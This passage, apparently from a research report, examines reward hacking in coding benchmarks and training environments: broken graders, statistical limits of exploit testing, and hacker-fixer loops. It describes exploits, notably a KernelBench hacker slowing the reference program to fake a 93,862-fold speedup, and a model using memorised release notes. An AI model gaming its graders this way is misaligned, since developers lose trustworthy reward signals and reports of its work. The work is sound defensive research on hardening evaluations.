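The audited problems were not a random sample, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the 500. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that tests pass incorrect solutions, but OpenAI mainly found that tests reject correct ones.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted audit judged 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken, while human reviewers put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and others were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. SWE-Bench Pro was also one of the four benchmarks that BenchJack's patches had largely secured,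 so a grader can be hard to tamper with and still accept bad solutions or reject good ones.

A grader that rejects good work does more harm in training than in a benchmark. If no honest solution can pass, only an exploit, a lucky guess or a memorised answer can earn reward. Jose and Stastny used such tasks to teach their model to exploit tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 nearly impossible problems from SWE-bench Verified. On one of them, its written reasoning used memorised information from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not mention.

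Developers have found the same error in their training environments. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found that their shop gave no credit to an agent that refunded a customer in full by instalments. A separate rounding error blocked honest full refunds but allowed lower ones. Zarov and colleagues made fixes in 23 environments that had blocked honest work or hidden its results. Before training, Xiaomi looks for both kinds of error by having an agent attempt each programming task four times. An auditing agent then judges each solution independently and flags passing solutions it considers wrong and failing solutions it considers right.

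### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer has repaired an environment, watches an agent make n independent attempts and sees no exploit. If the agent produces exploits at a rate of p per attempt, the probability of this clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 300 independent attempts find no loophole, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of a single attempt finding one is no higher than about 1%. At a 1% chance, all 300 attempts would fail about 5% of the time. For other large numbers of attempts, n, the limit is roughly 3/n.

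A test that finds no exploits can be too weak a guarantee, because training draws many more samples than a test does. In the experiments on exposure by Lyu and colleagues, a run had 300 steps with 256 responses each, or 76,800 in all. If the policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 300 attempts will miss it 97% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97). The same exploit would appear about 8 times in 76,800 training samples, even if training never made it more common.

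| Attempts without an exploit | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Exploits in 76,800 samples at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 48,500 |
| 49 | 5.9% | 4,600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 760 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 23 |
| 230,000 | 0.0013% | 1 |

To be confident that a training run would contain no more than one exploit on average, a developer would need about three times as many clean attempts as the run has samples. Few developers could run that many. The first row is relevant to the hacker-fixer loop, which counts a grader as robust after three failed attacks. The loop's attacks are not independent, because later ones build on earlier ones, but three failures are still little evidence that a grader is robust. On KernelBench, the version of the loop in which the hacker could not read the grader and fixers did not share repairs reached three failed attacks in its second round. Claude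 Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its attacks, the same rate as before any repairs.

Eight exploits in a training run may do no harm, since exploits in Lyu and colleagues' experiments spread only after being rewarded a few hundred times. Larger runs can come closer to that number. With 25,000 attempts per step, as in Xiaomi's training, an exploit that appears once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about 75 times in 30 steps.

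The calculation also assumes that the developer recognises every exploit. If the judge misses one in five exploits, 300 attempts with no detected exploit put the upper limit on the exploit rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%. The limit, like exposure, describes only the policy that made the attempts, so training can soon make it out of date.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran a test of this size on one of their shop tasks. In 300 episodes of random search, the highest score was 0.21, far below the pass mark of 0.72. This makes it unlikely that random actions pass more than about 1% of the time. In 300 episodes of hill climbing, a search that keeps improving on its best attempt so far, the highest score was 0.40. That is still well below the pass mark, but the difference shows how much the result depends on who or what is searching.

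### Attackers that can read the grader

An attacker with access to the grader can start from a particular check and work out what would satisfy it, even if an ordinary agent would rarely find the answer by chance. Similarly, someone who tries 300 random codes on a safe with 10,000 possible combinations has a 3% chance of opening it, but someone who can see the mechanism may need only one attempt.

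On one KernelBench task, a hacker that could read the grader noticed that the score was the reference program's running time divided by the submitted program's, so it slowed down the reference program. The grader then reported that the hacker's program ran 93,862 times faster than the reference. Hackers with access to the grader used this kind of exploit successfully twice. No model without access had the same idea in 49 attempts, though one could have.

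Without access to the graders, the three models in the audit by Zhong and colleagues found exploits for 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which could read the code, built an exploit that passed nearly all of the 89 tasks in the version it audited. Access probably explains much of the gap, because a flaw in the way every task runs is easy to see in the code and hard to infer from the instructions for a single task. The two teams also used different methods, which may explain some of the difference.

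Attacks cannot fully replace random sampling. A successful attack proves that a loophole exists, but not that training would find it. If an attack fails, a developer can't derive a figure like the 1% limit from it, because the attacker's attempts are not random samples of what the trained policy would do. To decide which loopholes to close first, the developer still needs to estimate the exposure of each exploit.

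### When the agents improve

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their loop can fix only the exploits its hacker finds. They argue that this matters less when the hacker and the model in training belong to the same generation, since the two are likely to find similar exploits. This seems reasonable at the start of training, but the model keeps learning from reward while the hacker's abilities stay the same unless someone replaces it. Zarov and colleagues needed repeated audits for this reason, and so did Xiaomi, even after its attacking agent had stopped finding new exploits.

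Giving the hacker access to the grader makes up for some of the difference in ability, as the KernelBench results show, but it made up for less on Terminal Bench. The hardened graders there let through 17% of the attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised alone and 39% of those that followed ideas from human researchers. Zhong and colleagues say that some of the human exploits required creative leaps that agents currently miss. If later models can make those leaps unaided, their success rate against the same graders could rise towards 39%. An older model's failure to find exploits is therefore weak evidence that a newer agent won't find any, and developers need to repeat the attack with each new model.
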